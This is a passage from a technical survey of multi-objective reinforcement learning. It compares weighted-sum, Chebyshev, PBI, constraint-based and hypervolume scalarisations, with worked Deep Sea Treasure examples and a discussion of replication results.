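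Mertens and colleagues argue that several timescales can matter at once. In their simulation, three workers with different skills share three toxic tasks over a 30-day month. The most dangerous task gives the most skilled worker a dose of about 17.5 a day and the least skilled about 56. An agent trained on single months (ESR) rotated the workers and kept each worker's monthly dose near the threshold of 400. An agent trained on the long-run average (SER) mostly protected the two more skilled workers, while the third received more exposure. A third agent, which scored each day separately, tended to leave workers on tasks that matched their skills.

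These results come from one invented problem, with three training runs per method and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms. The general argument doesn't depend on these results, though. Toxic substances can harm people through a single large dose or through years of small ones, and an employer who optimises for only one of these can miss the other.

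### Why a weight cannot pick out a mixture

Even a user who is happy with averages has a practical problem in Deep Sea Treasure, because no weight vector selects a particular mixture of the two ends of the front. At the switching weight of 0.128, both ends and every mixture of them maximise the weighted sum, so a learning algorithm may return any of them. At every other weight, only one of the two ends maximises it.

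Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a small example that has two states and two actions. γ is 0.5, and the next state is equally likely to be either one whatever the agent does. In the first state the actions earn (1, 5) and (5, 1), and in the second they earn (10, 1) and (5, 2). Starting from the first state, three deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal, with value vectors (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The weighted sum selects (4, 8.5) when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) when it is above 1/2. The other points on the front lie on the straight edges between these three. The agent can reach them only at a weight of exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and even then it may end up with any point on that edge.

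Their solution is to pay the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. They replace each reward vector R with

R + αH(π(s))·(1, …, 1),

where α sets the size of the bonus and H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities in that state. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. It is also strictly concave, which means that a blend of two different sets of probabilities has more entropy than the average of the two. Two different policies can therefore no longer tie for first place, because a blend would beat both. The flat edges of the front bulge outwards, and a line with a given slope touches a curved front at only one point. Lu and colleagues prove that each weight vector then has exactly one best value vector, and that this vector moves continuously as the weights change.

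In the two-state example, the best policy under this scheme takes each action with probability proportional to exp(w · Q/α), where Q is the action's vector of Q-values. With α = 0.5, the agent's actual rewards, not counting the bonus, change as follows:

| Weight on the first objective | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | (6.5, 8) | (8.3, 6.2) |
| 0.50 | anywhere from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) | (9.5, 5.0) |
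| 0.55 | (12.5, 2) | (10.6, 3.9) |

Changing the weight now shifts the result gradually instead of abruptly, but the agent sometimes takes actions that are outright worse. With α = 0.5, all three results are within 0.1 of the original front. With α = 5 and equal weights, the agent gets (8.5, 5.2), while the original front offers (8.5, 6.0).

Lu and colleagues built a learning algorithm, CAPQL, on this idea and tested it on four simulated robots. Its average scores were higher than those of two earlier methods based on weighted sums, and its results varied less between training runs. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, raising α to 0.8 lowered final performance, as the theory predicts. But Lu and colleagues drew the test weights from a fairly narrow range around equal weights, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well CAPQL works for users with strong preferences.

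Later tests of CAPQL were less favourable. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that CAPQL found only one or two Pareto-optimal solutions on two-objective versions of the Ant and Humanoid robots. The paper's own method also uses a weighted sum but applies the weights later in each update. Its hypervolume was 2.6 times CAPQL's on Ant and 2.4 times on Humanoid. The comparison deserves some caution because the paper is introducing a rival method, but such a large gap between two weighted-sum methods suggests that the difficulty often lies in the training rather than the shape of the front. The paper also finds that the updates favoured by different objectives conflicted in 36% to 53% of training steps.

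### Non-linear preferences and deterministic policies

Some users want a specific point on a flat edge. For example, a user might need an average of at least 50 units of treasure per trip and otherwise want the trips to be as short as possible. The best mixture makes the long trip with probability 49/123, or about 0.398, and takes 8.2 steps on average. Adjusting the weights won't find this mixture, but it is easy to calculate once the agent has learned the policies at the two ends of the edge, which takes one training run with a weight below 0.128 and one with a weight above it. A non-linear preference about averages is therefore an obstacle to choosing a policy with weights, but the weighted sum can still be used to learn the policies to mix.

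This solution is unavailable if the agent has to use a deterministic policy. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines. They also describe a dam controller with some chance of emptying the reservoir onto the town below, which would be unacceptable however good its other outcomes were. In Deep Sea Treasure, if policies can't be mixed, all eight intermediate treasures are back on the front, but no choice of weights can select them.

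Lu and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, so agents often end up with one even when nobody has asked for it. For example, an agent that learns Q-values and then takes the highest-scoring action in each state always follows a deterministic policy. If its designer trains it with many weight vectors but never mixes the resulting policies, it will miss the same compromises as if randomising were forbidden.

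A deterministic policy can also take the past into account, for instance by making the long trip whenever its average so far has fallen below a target. Hayes and colleagues note that policies with this kind of memory can Pareto-dominate stationary deterministic ones. They avoid randomisation but don't solve the problem of single episodes, since a patient gains nothing when the policy alternates treatments across other people.

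### Models that cannot represent every mixture

The convexity proof assumes that the agent can set its action probabilities independently in each state. A tabular policy allows this, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, and a small one may be unable to represent the policy that the proof constructs. The set of results the network can attain may then be non-convex, even if its policies are randomised.

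*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of limit outside reinforcement learning, in networks that make several predictions from the same input. Each prediction task has its own error, and training minimises a weighted sum of the errors. The networks are linear, with one hidden layer shared by all tasks. If this layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible error at the same time, so there is no trade-off. If it has fewer, lowering one task's error can raise another's.

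With a single hidden unit and k tasks, the attainable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, or four for three tasks. A well-balanced Pareto-optimal solution can lie in a valley where these surfaces meet, where no choice of weights will reach it. Under mild assumptions, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole front only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. The condition fails, for example, if task 1 is positively correlated with tasks 2 and 3 but tasks 2 and 3 are negatively correlated with each other. Flipping one task's sign reverses two of the three correlations, so at least one always stays negative. If the best predictions point in random directions, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

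To test this, Hu and colleagues trained networks to predict three of the seven torques in a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks at the expense of the rest. Two algorithms that adjust the balance between tasks during training found solutions in the middle of the front.

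This shows that the obstacle can be real even with an enormous number of weights, but it may not be common in larger systems. The proofs cover only linear networks whose hidden layer has either one unit or one fewer than there are tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in several experiments with modern non-linear networks, carefully tuned weighted sums did at least as well as more specialised methods.

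They show that randomising removes the dents here too. If a system keeps two trained networks and picks one at random for each input, its expected errors are weighted averages of the two networks' errors, so the attainable set becomes convex. However, the system has to store both networks, and each prediction still comes from a network that may be good at one task and poor at another.

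## Chebyshev and other scores that reach non-convex regions

Mixing policies doesn't help a designer who must deploy one deterministic policy, or a user who gets only one episode. Changing the score can still give them a compromise such as the treasure worth 50. The best-known alternative to the weighted sum is Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation, which scores a policy only by its largest weighted shortfall from a target on any one objective.

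### A score with a square corner

The target is the reference point z, a vector at least as good as the best attainable value on every objective. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, define a score equivalent to

C(V, w) = maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ),

where the maximum runs over the objectives and a lower score is better. They set each zᵢ to the highest attainable value of objective i plus a small positive constant. The difference zᵢ − Vᵢ is the shortfall on objective i. If a policy has shortfalls of 0.6 and 0.4 and both weights are 0.5, its score is 0.3. Removing the second shortfall entirely would leave the score at 0.3.

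All vectors with a score of at most c satisfy Vᵢ ≥ zᵢ − c/wᵢ on every objective. With two objectives, they fill a quadrant whose square corner is at the lower left. The corner starts at the reference point when c = 0 and moves down and to the left as c increases, along a straight line whose direction depends on the weights. The solution is the first attainable vector that the quadrant touches. The corner can enter a dent between the outermost points of the attainable set, whereas the straight line of a weighted sum stops at those points.

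*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* notes that every Pareto-optimal vector minimises the Chebyshev score for some weights if the reference point is suitably placed. Suppose P is Pareto-optimal and the reference point z is better than P on every objective. If each weight is proportional to 1/(zᵢ − Pᵢ), P's weighted shortfalls all equal the same number c. A vector with a lower score would need every weighted shortfall to be below c, so it would beat P on every objective. This is impossible because P is Pareto-optimal.

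The argument holds for any shape of front, whether or not policies are deterministic. The small constant in z is necessary because P may already have the best attainable value on one objective. Without the constant, P's shortfall from z on that objective would be zero, and the formula for the weight would divide by zero.

### Deep Sea Treasure on a common scale

Suppose we again rescale treasure and time to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The reference point is then (1, 1), and leaving out the small constant makes no difference to this example. A treasure worth T that takes n steps has a treasure shortfall of (124 − T)/123 and a time shortfall of (n − 1)/18. With weight w on treasure and 1 − w on time, each treasure wins for some range of w:

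| Treasure | Treasure shortfall | Time shortfall | Winning weights on treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0 to 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.111 | 0.100 to 0.183 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.222 | 0.183 to 0.253 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.333 | 0.253 to 0.287 |
| 8 | 0.943 | 0.389 | 0.287 to 0.320 |
| 16 | 0.878 | 0.444 | 0.320 to 0.432 |
| 24 | 0.813 | 0.667 | 0.432 to 0.470 |
| 50 | 0.602 | 0.722 | 0.470 to 0.596 |
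| 74 | 0.407 | 0.889 | 0.596 to 0.711 |
| 124 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.711 to 1 |

At equal weights, the treasure worth 50, which no weighted sum can select, has the lowest score, 0.361. The treasure worth 24 is next with 0.407, and the two ends of the front score 0.5 each. The treasure worth 50 lies at (0.398, 0.278), so the lower edge of the square corner touches it when the corner is at (0.278, 0.278).

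Each treasure's range of weights ends where it ties with a neighbour. At that weight, the poorer treasure's score comes from its treasure shortfall and the richer one's from its time shortfall. The best treasure changes from the 16 to the 24 when 0.878w = 0.667(1 − w), or w = 0.432, and from the 24 to the 50 when 0.813w = 0.722(1 − w), or w = 0.470. A grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has no point between 0.432 and 0.470, so it misses the 24. It also misses the 5, and the treasures worth 1 and 2 tie at exactly 0.1, so the grid's 11 weights find seven or eight of the ten treasures, compared with two for the weighted sum. *The MOEADr Package* (2018), which describes optimisation software, also warns that evenly spaced Chebyshev weights need not give well-spread solutions.

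Without rescaling, equal weights select the farthest treasure. Its shortfalls are 0 units of treasure and 18 steps, so it scores 9, while the treasures worth 74 and 50 score 25 and 37. Every treasure is still selected for some weights, but all except the farthest require a weight on treasure below 0.265. Rescaling changes which weights select each solution without changing which solutions the Chebyshev score can reach.

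The Chebyshev score also helps when the agent can mix policies. If the agent makes the long trip with probability p and the shortest trip otherwise, its average treasure shortfall is 1 − p and its average time shortfall is p. The score is lowest when w(1 − p) = (1 − w)p, which simplifies to p = w, so a weight of 0.4 on treasure makes 40% of trips long. With a weighted sum, all the mixtures tie at a single weight, and no mixture is ever the unique optimum. Qiu and colleagues make this argument for flat parts of a front in general, and it's a good reason to use the Chebyshev score even where the front has no non-convex regions.

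### Weights as tolerated shortfalls

The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between objectives, while those in the Chebyshev score set how much shortfall the user will tolerate on one objective relative to another. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* that, under mild conditions, all the weighted shortfalls are equal at the optimum. The unweighted shortfalls are then inversely proportional to the weights. For example, with weights of 0.75 on treasure and 0.25 on time, the target time shortfall is three times the treasure shortfall. On a front with only ten points, the agent can usually only get close to the target ratio.

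This score has no fixed exchange rate between objectives. At equal weights, the score of the treasure worth 50 comes entirely from its time shortfall, so it would still be 0.361 if the treasure were worth 100. Extra treasure changes the score only when the treasure shortfall is the larger of the two. This suits a user who wants to avoid doing badly on any objective, but not one who would accept a slightly worse time for a much richer treasure.

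Papers also differ on whether a larger weight makes an objective more or less important. *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Li, 2024) gives a basic Chebyshev formula that multiplies each shortfall by its weight and a later variant that divides by it. If the formula divides, a larger weight means the user tolerates a larger shortfall, so the same weight vector can express opposite preferences in two programs.

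The reference point affects the result as much as the weights do. Suppose the weights are equal and the scale is fixed, but the designer has to guess the value of the best treasure. If the designer correctly guesses 124, the agent chooses the 50. If the guess is 248, every policy appears to fall far short on treasure, and the agent chooses the 124. If the guess is 60, the agent chooses the 8. The theorem does not cover reference points that some policies exceed, and versions of the formula that use absolute differences penalise a policy for exceeding the target.

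Someone must therefore know or estimate the best value of each objective. One way is to train a separate agent on each objective first, which takes extra runs. Van Moffaert and colleagues instead use the best values seen so far during training, plus a constant, so the meaning of the weights shifts whenever the agent finds a better value.

### Ties with dominated solutions

The Chebyshev score can tie a Pareto-optimal policy with one that it dominates. With weights of 0.4 on treasure and 0.6 on time, the direct nine-step route to the treasure worth 16 has weighted shortfalls of 0.351 in treasure and 0.267 in time. An 11-step detour to the same treasure has the same treasure shortfall but a time shortfall of 0.333. Both routes score 0.351, the lowest score on the map, so the agent may choose the detour. The detour is weakly Pareto-optimal, because no policy gets more treasure in less time.

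With a weighted sum, this kind of tie appears only if some weight is zero, but with the Chebyshev score it can appear even when all weights are positive. Qiu and colleagues prove that the minimisers of the Chebyshev score under positive weights are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal policies. If only one policy minimises the score, it is fully Pareto-optimal, but a learning algorithm can't easily determine whether other policies also minimise it.

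The usual repair adds a small multiple of the total shortfall:

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ (zᵢ − Vᵢ), with ρ > 0.

The augmented Chebyshev score adds ρ times the total shortfall to the largest weighted shortfall. A dominated policy has a larger total shortfall than the policy that dominates it, and its largest weighted shortfall is at least as large, so it scores strictly worse. With ρ = 0.01, the direct route to the 16 scores 0.3644 and the detour scores 0.3656, where lower is better. The extra term slightly widens the square corner of the score's contours, and a wider corner can't enter every dent in the front.

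Li says there is no rule of thumb for setting ρ. In Deep Sea Treasure, each of the ten treasures can still be selected with some weights at ρ = 0.01. Above about 0.0145, no weights select the treasure worth 2, which lies exactly on the straight line between its two neighbours. The treasure worth 24 can be selected until ρ reaches about 0.176. A safe value therefore depends on how deep the dents in the front are, which the designer usually doesn't know beforehand. The designer can avoid this problem by breaking ties separately, choosing the policy with the smallest total shortfall among those with the lowest Chebyshev score.

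### The smooth version

Neural networks learn by following the slope of a score, and the Chebyshev score has a kink wherever its largest weighted shortfall switches from one objective to another. Lin and colleagues note that, when all the objectives are convex functions, getting within an error ε of the optimum can take on the order of 1/ε² steps for a score with kinks, compared with 1/ε for a smooth one. They therefore replace the maximum with

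μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/μ).

The exponential makes the largest weighted shortfall dominate the sum, more strongly as the parameter μ gets smaller. With m objectives, the smooth score is at least the ordinary Chebyshev score and exceeds it by at most μ log m. Each training step works like a step on a weighted sum whose weights shift towards whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall. For the treasure worth 50 at equal weights, μ = 0.1 puts about 65% of the emphasis on time and 35% on treasure, while μ = 0.01 puts more than 99% on time.

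If all the weights are positive, a dominated policy always scores worse than the policy that dominates it, because every shortfall contributes to the sum. The smooth version therefore needs no extra term to rule out policies that are only weakly optimal. Lin and colleagues prove that it can reach the whole front with any μ if the front is convex, but otherwise only if μ is small enough. A large μ makes the score behave like a weighted sum. In the rescaled Deep Sea Treasure, equal weights select the 50 at μ = 0.1, but at μ = 0.5 the two ends of the front tie for first. No weights select the 24 at μ = 0.1, but a weight of 0.45 on treasure selects it at μ = 0.01.

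The smoothing made a large difference in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, which was not on reinforcement learning. They trained a single network to label objects, estimate depth and predict surface orientation in pictures of indoor scenes. Compared with using a separate network for each task, average performance fell by 5.67% with the ordinary Chebyshev score and rose by 8.54% with the smooth one. An equally weighted sum gained 0.88%, so it did better than the ordinary Chebyshev score, even though the latter can in theory reach more of the front.

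They also tested four values of μ on five engineering design problems, and no value was best on all of them. For a rocket injector, the hypervolume missing from the learned front was 0.0273 with the ordinary Chebyshev score, which has no smoothing. Light smoothing (μ = 0.01) reduced this to 0.0195, but heavier smoothing (μ = 1) increased it to 0.0324.

### Penalty boundary intersection

Penalty boundary intersection (PBI) comes from evolutionary optimisation, where an algorithm repeatedly varies a population of solutions and keeps the better ones. The designer draws a line from the reference point in a chosen direction w, and the score rewards solutions that are close to the reference point and close to the line. If s = z − V is the vector of shortfalls, the score to minimise is d₁ + θd₂, with

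d₁ = s · w/‖w‖ and d₂ = ‖s − d₁w/‖w‖‖.

The term d₁ is the solution's distance from the reference point along the line, d₂ is its distance from the line, and θ sets the penalty on d₂. The vector w is a direction of shortfall, so a larger entry means the user tolerates more shortfall on that objective.

At θ = 0 the penalty disappears and PBI is equivalent to a weighted sum. At θ = 1 it is equivalent to the Chebyshev score only for two equally weighted objectives, where d₁ + d₂ equals √2 times the larger shortfall, although Li states the equivalence without this restriction. With equal weights in the rescaled Deep Sea Treasure, the treasure worth 50 beats both ends of the front once θ exceeds about 0.37.

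According to *Decomposition-Based Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm Design under Two Algorithm Frameworks* (2020), people commonly use θ = 5, but that is too high for this map. The direct route to the 50 scores 1.36, the best result on the front, but a 15-step route to the 24 gets a lower, better score of 1.25. The 50 has more treasure and takes only 14 steps, but PBI gives the worse route the better score because its two shortfalls are more nearly equal. The 50 scores better than this route only if θ is below about 3.1.

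The right θ therefore depends on the shape of the front, as *A collaborative decomposition-based evolutionary algorithm integrating normal and penalty-based boundary intersection* (2022) also notes. Li describes a scheme that raises θ from 1 to 10 during a run, so that solutions first move towards the front and then spread out along it. This may well help a population of solutions, but a high final θ can still favour dominated ones, so the designer should check the results for dominance.

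### Bounds instead of weights

In the ε-constraint method, the designer picks one objective to maximise and sets a minimum value for each of the others. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* presents it as an alternative to the weighted sum, which is particularly useful in convex problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, maximising treasure within 14 steps selects the treasure worth 50, and a limit of 13 steps selects the one worth 24. The method needs no reference point or common scale, and its settings are in units that a user understands.

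Maximising one objective subject to bounds on the others can also reach every Pareto-optimal policy. If the bounds equal such a policy's own values on the other objectives, no policy can meet them and do better on the remaining objective, because it would dominate a Pareto-optimal policy. If the agent may mix policies and the limit applies to the average, a limit of 14 steps allows an average of 89.8 units of treasure instead of 50.

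If a bound is impossible to meet, the method returns nothing. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* points out that sensible bounds are hard to choose without knowing where the front lies, and that the method can also return weakly optimal solutions. With a limit of 12 steps, for example, the 9-step and 11-step routes to the treasure worth 16 both meet the bound and tie on treasure. The designer can break the tie by choosing the shorter route.

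Thresholded lexicographic ordering turns the bounds into a ranking. The designer orders the objectives by priority and gives each one except the last a threshold. Any value above its threshold counts as equal to the threshold. The agent compares policies on the first objective and moves to the next only if they tie. If treasure comes first with a threshold of 50, the treasures worth 50, 74 and 124 tie, and the agent chooses the 50 because it takes the fewest steps to reach. Van Moffaert and colleagues mention an early method of this kind in reinforcement learning.

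Unlike the ε-constraint method, this ordering always selects a policy. If the threshold were 200, no treasure would meet it, and the agent would take the richest one. But a small change in the threshold can change the choice abruptly. Raising it from 50 to 51 sends the submarine to the treasure worth 74, three steps further away, because missing the threshold by one unit outweighs any saving of time. This is reasonable if the threshold is a legal limit or a safety margin, but harder to justify if it's a round number someone picked. The ordering also ignores differences above a threshold, so it can rank a policy equal to one that dominates it unless a final comparison uses the full values.

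### Hypervolume as a score

Hypervolume usually measures a finished set of solutions, but an algorithm can also use it to choose the next one. The algorithm scores each candidate by how much it would increase the hypervolume of the solutions found so far. This requires a poor reference point and a record of earlier solutions, but no weights.

With the poor point at zero treasure and 25 steps, the first choice in Deep Sea Treasure is the treasure worth 124, which covers an area of 744. The treasure worth 50 then adds the most area, 50 × 5 = 250, because it takes five fewer steps to reach than the first. The treasures worth 16 and 74 come third and fourth, adding 80 and 48. The nearest treasure would have added only 18 in the second round, although it is one of the two solutions that a weighted sum finds. Points in non-convex regions can be chosen because every new point on the front that beats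 the poor point adds some area.

The drawback is that the user can't ask for a particular trade-off. The order of the solutions also depends on the poor point. Moving it from 25 steps to 20 puts the 50 first, because the 50 then covers 300 and the 124 covers only 124. *GraphAllocBench* adds that hypervolume takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives. Hypervolume therefore seems better suited to producing a set of solutions to choose from than to finding the one a particular person wants.

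### What the scores need and how they perform

For a finite set of policies, the scores compare as follows:

| Score | What the designer sets | Pareto-optimal policies it can select | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weights | Only supported ones | Misses the non-convex regions |
| Chebyshev | Weights, reference point | All | Can tie with dominated policies |
| Augmented Chebyshev | Weights, reference point, ρ | All, if ρ is small enough | A larger ρ loses shallow dents |
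| Smooth Chebyshev | Weights, reference point, μ | All, if μ is small enough | A larger μ acts like a weighted sum |
| PBI | Direction, reference point, θ | All, if θ is large enough | A large θ can favour dominated policies |
| ε-constraint | Bounds on all objectives but one | All | Bounds may be impossible to meet |
| Thresholded lexicographic ordering | Priorities, thresholds | All | Tiny misses outweigh large gains |
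| Hypervolume gain | Poor point, earlier solutions | All that beat the poor point | Gives the user no control |

*GraphAllocBench* compares the Chebyshev score, PBI and the smooth Chebyshev score for training an agent that allocates a simulated city's resources between competing demands. The agent receives the weights as an input, so a single policy can serve different users. The smooth Chebyshev score gave the most robust hypervolume on highly non-convex fronts, but the paper reports no figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

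With the smooth score, their agent achieved 100% of the ideal hypervolume on a simple problem with a convex front, but 28.2% and 29.5% on the two hardest non-convex problems. Three other learning algorithms did worse on both of the hard problems, achieving 6.5% to 21.1% on the first and 1.3% to 19.7% on the second. This ranking is uncertain because the algorithms differ in much more than the scores they use, and the 28.2% result had a standard deviation of 21.3 percentage points across five training runs.

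Even the best agent still missed about 70% of the hypervolume, although its score can in theory select the whole front. The shape of the front is probably only part of the reason. The fronts of both problems have gaps, and some objectives give no reward until production passes a certain level. On the first problem, the agent often spent resources on an objective but stopped before receiving any reward.

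## Using a non-linear score inside reinforcement learning

Someone comparing finished trips in Deep Sea Treasure can use the Chebyshev score to select any treasure on the Pareto front. But an agent in training chooses one move at a time, and a score may rank moves wrongly even if it ranks finished trips correctly.

### Why past reward matters

Suppose a user wants the worse of two objectives to be as good as possible, so the score is min(V₁, V₂). The agent has already collected (1, 0), and its last action can add either (0.4, 0.4) or (0, 1). The totals would be (1.4, 0.4) and (1, 1), which score 0.4 and 1, so the agent should add (0, 1), even though (0, 1) alone scores 0 and (0.4, 0.4) alone scores 0.4. If it had collected (0, 1) instead, the totals would be (0.4, 1.4) and (0, 2), which score 0.4 and 0, so it should add (0.4, 0.4). The best action depends on what the agent has already received,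 even if everything else about its situation is the same.

A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because w · (past + future) = w · past + w · future. The past adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it. Q-learning, the standard method for learning Q-values, relies on this. It uses the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Ding and colleagues point out in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that non-linear scores violate this equation.

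The same thing can happen in Deep Sea Treasure. With equal weights on the rescaled map, the trip with the best Chebyshev score collects the treasure worth 50 in 14 steps. Suppose the submarine has taken 13 steps and is directly above this treasure. It can collect the 50 with one more step or go on to the 124, which is six steps away. Lower scores are better:

| Treasure | Whole trip | Score | Remaining trip | Score |
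|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | (50, −14) | 0.361 | (50, −1) | 0.301 |
| 124 | (124, −19) | 0.500 | (124, −6) | 0.139 |

An agent that considers only the remaining trip turns away from the 50 and ends up making the longest trip on the map.

The usual remedy is to add the accumulated reward to the state, so that being above the 50 after 13 steps counts as a different state from being there after 15. The agent adds the reward so far to the reward it expects from each action, and scores the total. If it discounts rewards, it also needs to know how many steps have passed, because this determines how much future rewards count relative to past ones.

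Adding the accumulated rewards to the state makes the number of states much larger. In Deep Sea Treasure, the only reward before the end of a trip is the time penalty, so with a limit of 25 steps the 60 positions become at most 1,500 states. The number grows much faster in other problems. If an agent earns one point on one of three objectives at every step, there are 5,151 possible totals after 100 steps. With five objectives there are about 4.6 million. A tabular method has to learn a separate value for each. A neural network can take the totals as extra inputs and generalise between them, but it still has to learn how they change the best action.

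### Goals that a single reward cannot express

Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of one reward, runs into the same difficulty. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a single-number reward that depends only on the current step can express a multi-objective goal only if the goal amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the objectives.

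For example, suppose one policy has the value vector (2, 0), another has (0, 2), and tossing a coin to choose between them gives (1, 1) on average. If the user applies the min score to averages, the two policies tie at 0 and the coin toss scores 1. Under any single reward, the value of the coin toss is the average of the two policies' values. If the policies tie, the coin toss must tie with them, so no single reward can reproduce the user's ranking.

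Adding accumulated reward to the state removes this limit for users who care about the score of each episode (the ESR criterion). If rewards aren't discounted, the designer can reward each step with the change in score, f(new total) − f(old total). These changes add up to the score of the final total, apart from a constant. In the first example, going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) would earn 1 and going to (1.4, 0.4) would earn 0.4, so an ordinary algorithm would learn the right action. This doesn't work for users who care about the score of the average outcome (SER), because that score isn't a sum of anything the agent receives in a single episode.

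### Scalarised Q-learning

The algorithm that Van Moffaert and colleagues published in 2013 keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and applies the score only when it compares actions. It works as follows:

1. Fill the table Q(s, a, o) with optimistic values, so that untried actions look attractive.
2. In the current state, calculate each action's score from its Q-values, using a weighted sum, the Chebyshev score or any other scalarisation.
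3. Usually take the action with the best score, but sometimes take a random one.
4. Observe the reward vector r and the next state s′, and find the action a′ with the best score in s′.
5. Update the table for every objective o: Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α[rₒ + γQ(s′, a′, o) − Q(s, a, o)].

The learning rate α was 0.1, so each update moved an estimate a tenth of the way towards its new target value. The estimates for all objectives have to be updated using the same next action a′. If each were updated using the action that is best for its own objective, the treasure estimate could be based on a long trip and the time estimate on a short one, and no single trip could achieve both values.

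With a weighted sum, this procedure learns the same policy as ordinary Q-learning on a single weighted reward. With the Chebyshev score, the agent scores only the rewards still to come, so it can make the mistake described above. The agent's moving reference point can also change the preferred action even if the Q-values stay the same. Van Moffaert and colleagues write that the algorithm is guaranteed to converge if the agent tries every action often enough, but that guarantee comes from ordinary Q-learning and doesn't apply to the Chebyshev version. Shah and Jeewa note that this version may not converge to a Pareto-optimal solution.

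### Eight treasures or three

The first results looked very good for the Chebyshev score. On Deep Sea Treasure, Van Moffaert and colleagues found eight of the ten treasures with it and two with the weighted sum. They also tested a version of Mountain Car in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to escape a valley while minimising time, accelerations and reversals. With 64 weight vectors, the Chebyshev agents found 38 non-dominated solutions and the weighted-sum agents 25. They concluded that the Chebyshev score finds solutions on fronts of any shape, spreads them better than the weighted sum does and depends less on the weights.

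Shah and Jeewa repeated the Deep Sea Treasure experiment in 2025 with the same algorithm, 11 weight vectors and much longer training (400,000 steps per agent). With the weighted sum, the agents again found two treasures, but with the Chebyshev score they found only three. These always included the nearest and the farthest. The third was usually the treasure worth 3, but in some runs it was the one worth 2 or the one worth 74.

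The two studies probably counted different things. Van Moffaert and colleagues describe their eight solutions as final policies, but they also report that one training run with a single weight vector produced six different solutions. Following a finished table greedily on a map with no randomness gives only one route, unless actions tie. Most of the six must therefore have come from earlier in training, and the count of eight may include such solutions too. Shah and Jeewa tested the current policies every 1,000 steps and saw agents find solutions and then lose them. The counts fluctuated before they settled, so Shah and Jeewa don't think overtraining caused the losses.

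Both studies used γ = 0.9 and a reference point 4 above the best value on each objective. With these settings, the Chebyshev score should have found five treasures (1, 5, 16, 50 and 124) across the 11 weight vectors, if the best values are the discounted totals of whole trips and every agent ends with the best trip for its weights. The 2013 count is higher and the 2025 count is lower. Ignoring past reward and moving the reference point during training could each explain part of the 2025 result, but neither study tested these explanations separately.

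The weighted sum did better in Shah and Jeewa's other experiment. In Four-Room, an agent collects red circles, green triangles and blue squares on its way to a goal, and each shape is a separate objective. With 64 weight vectors, the weighted sum achieved a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for the Chebyshev score. The weighted sum also found more solutions, 12 against 9 in the paper's table and 14 against 11 in its text. Chebyshev agents mostly balanced triangles and squares. They stopped finding new solutions after 400,000 steps, while weighted-sum agents were still finding them after 600,000. Nobody knows the true front of Four-Room, so it isn't clear how much either method missed.

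### Learning without a score

Shah and Jeewa also tested Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014. It uses no weights. For each action, it stores the immediate reward separately from a set of value vectors that could follow, and it discards any dominated vectors.

For example, from the square above the treasure worth 50, moving down leads to (50, −1), and moving right can lead to (74, −4) or (124, −6). None of these dominates another, so the agent keeps all three. One step earlier on the route, the vectors become (50, −2), (74, −5) and (124, −7). The agent can discard dominated vectors without knowing the past, because adding the same past reward to two vectors never changes whether one dominates the other. The user then chooses from the complete trips available at the starting square, where the agent has not yet received any reward.

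Pareto Q-learning found nine treasures and settled after about 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the other two methods. Those nine are the whole Pareto front at γ = 0.9. Shah and Jeewa count the treasure worth 24 as its one miss, but the treasure worth 16 dominates it at that discount factor.

Discounting also helps explain why Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) found that their Chebyshev agents almost never went to the treasure worth 24. They suggested that their grid of weights was too coarse to select it. This is true without discounting, but their agents also used γ = 0.9, so no grid would have made that treasure a good choice.

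The main drawback of Pareto Q-learning is memory use, since it stores a set of vectors for every action instead of a single vector. Shah and Jeewa could not run it on Four-Room because there were too many combinations of states and actions.

### When outcomes depend on chance

If the environment is random and the user cares about average outcomes, knowing the accumulated reward is not always enough to choose the best action. That choice can also depend on what happens in other episodes, including those that never reach the current state.

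Ding and colleagues studied this in Space Traders, a task with two decisions. A ship takes cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly directly, take a slower but safer indirect route, or teleport. The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. The best policy is to fly directly to B and return by the indirect route.

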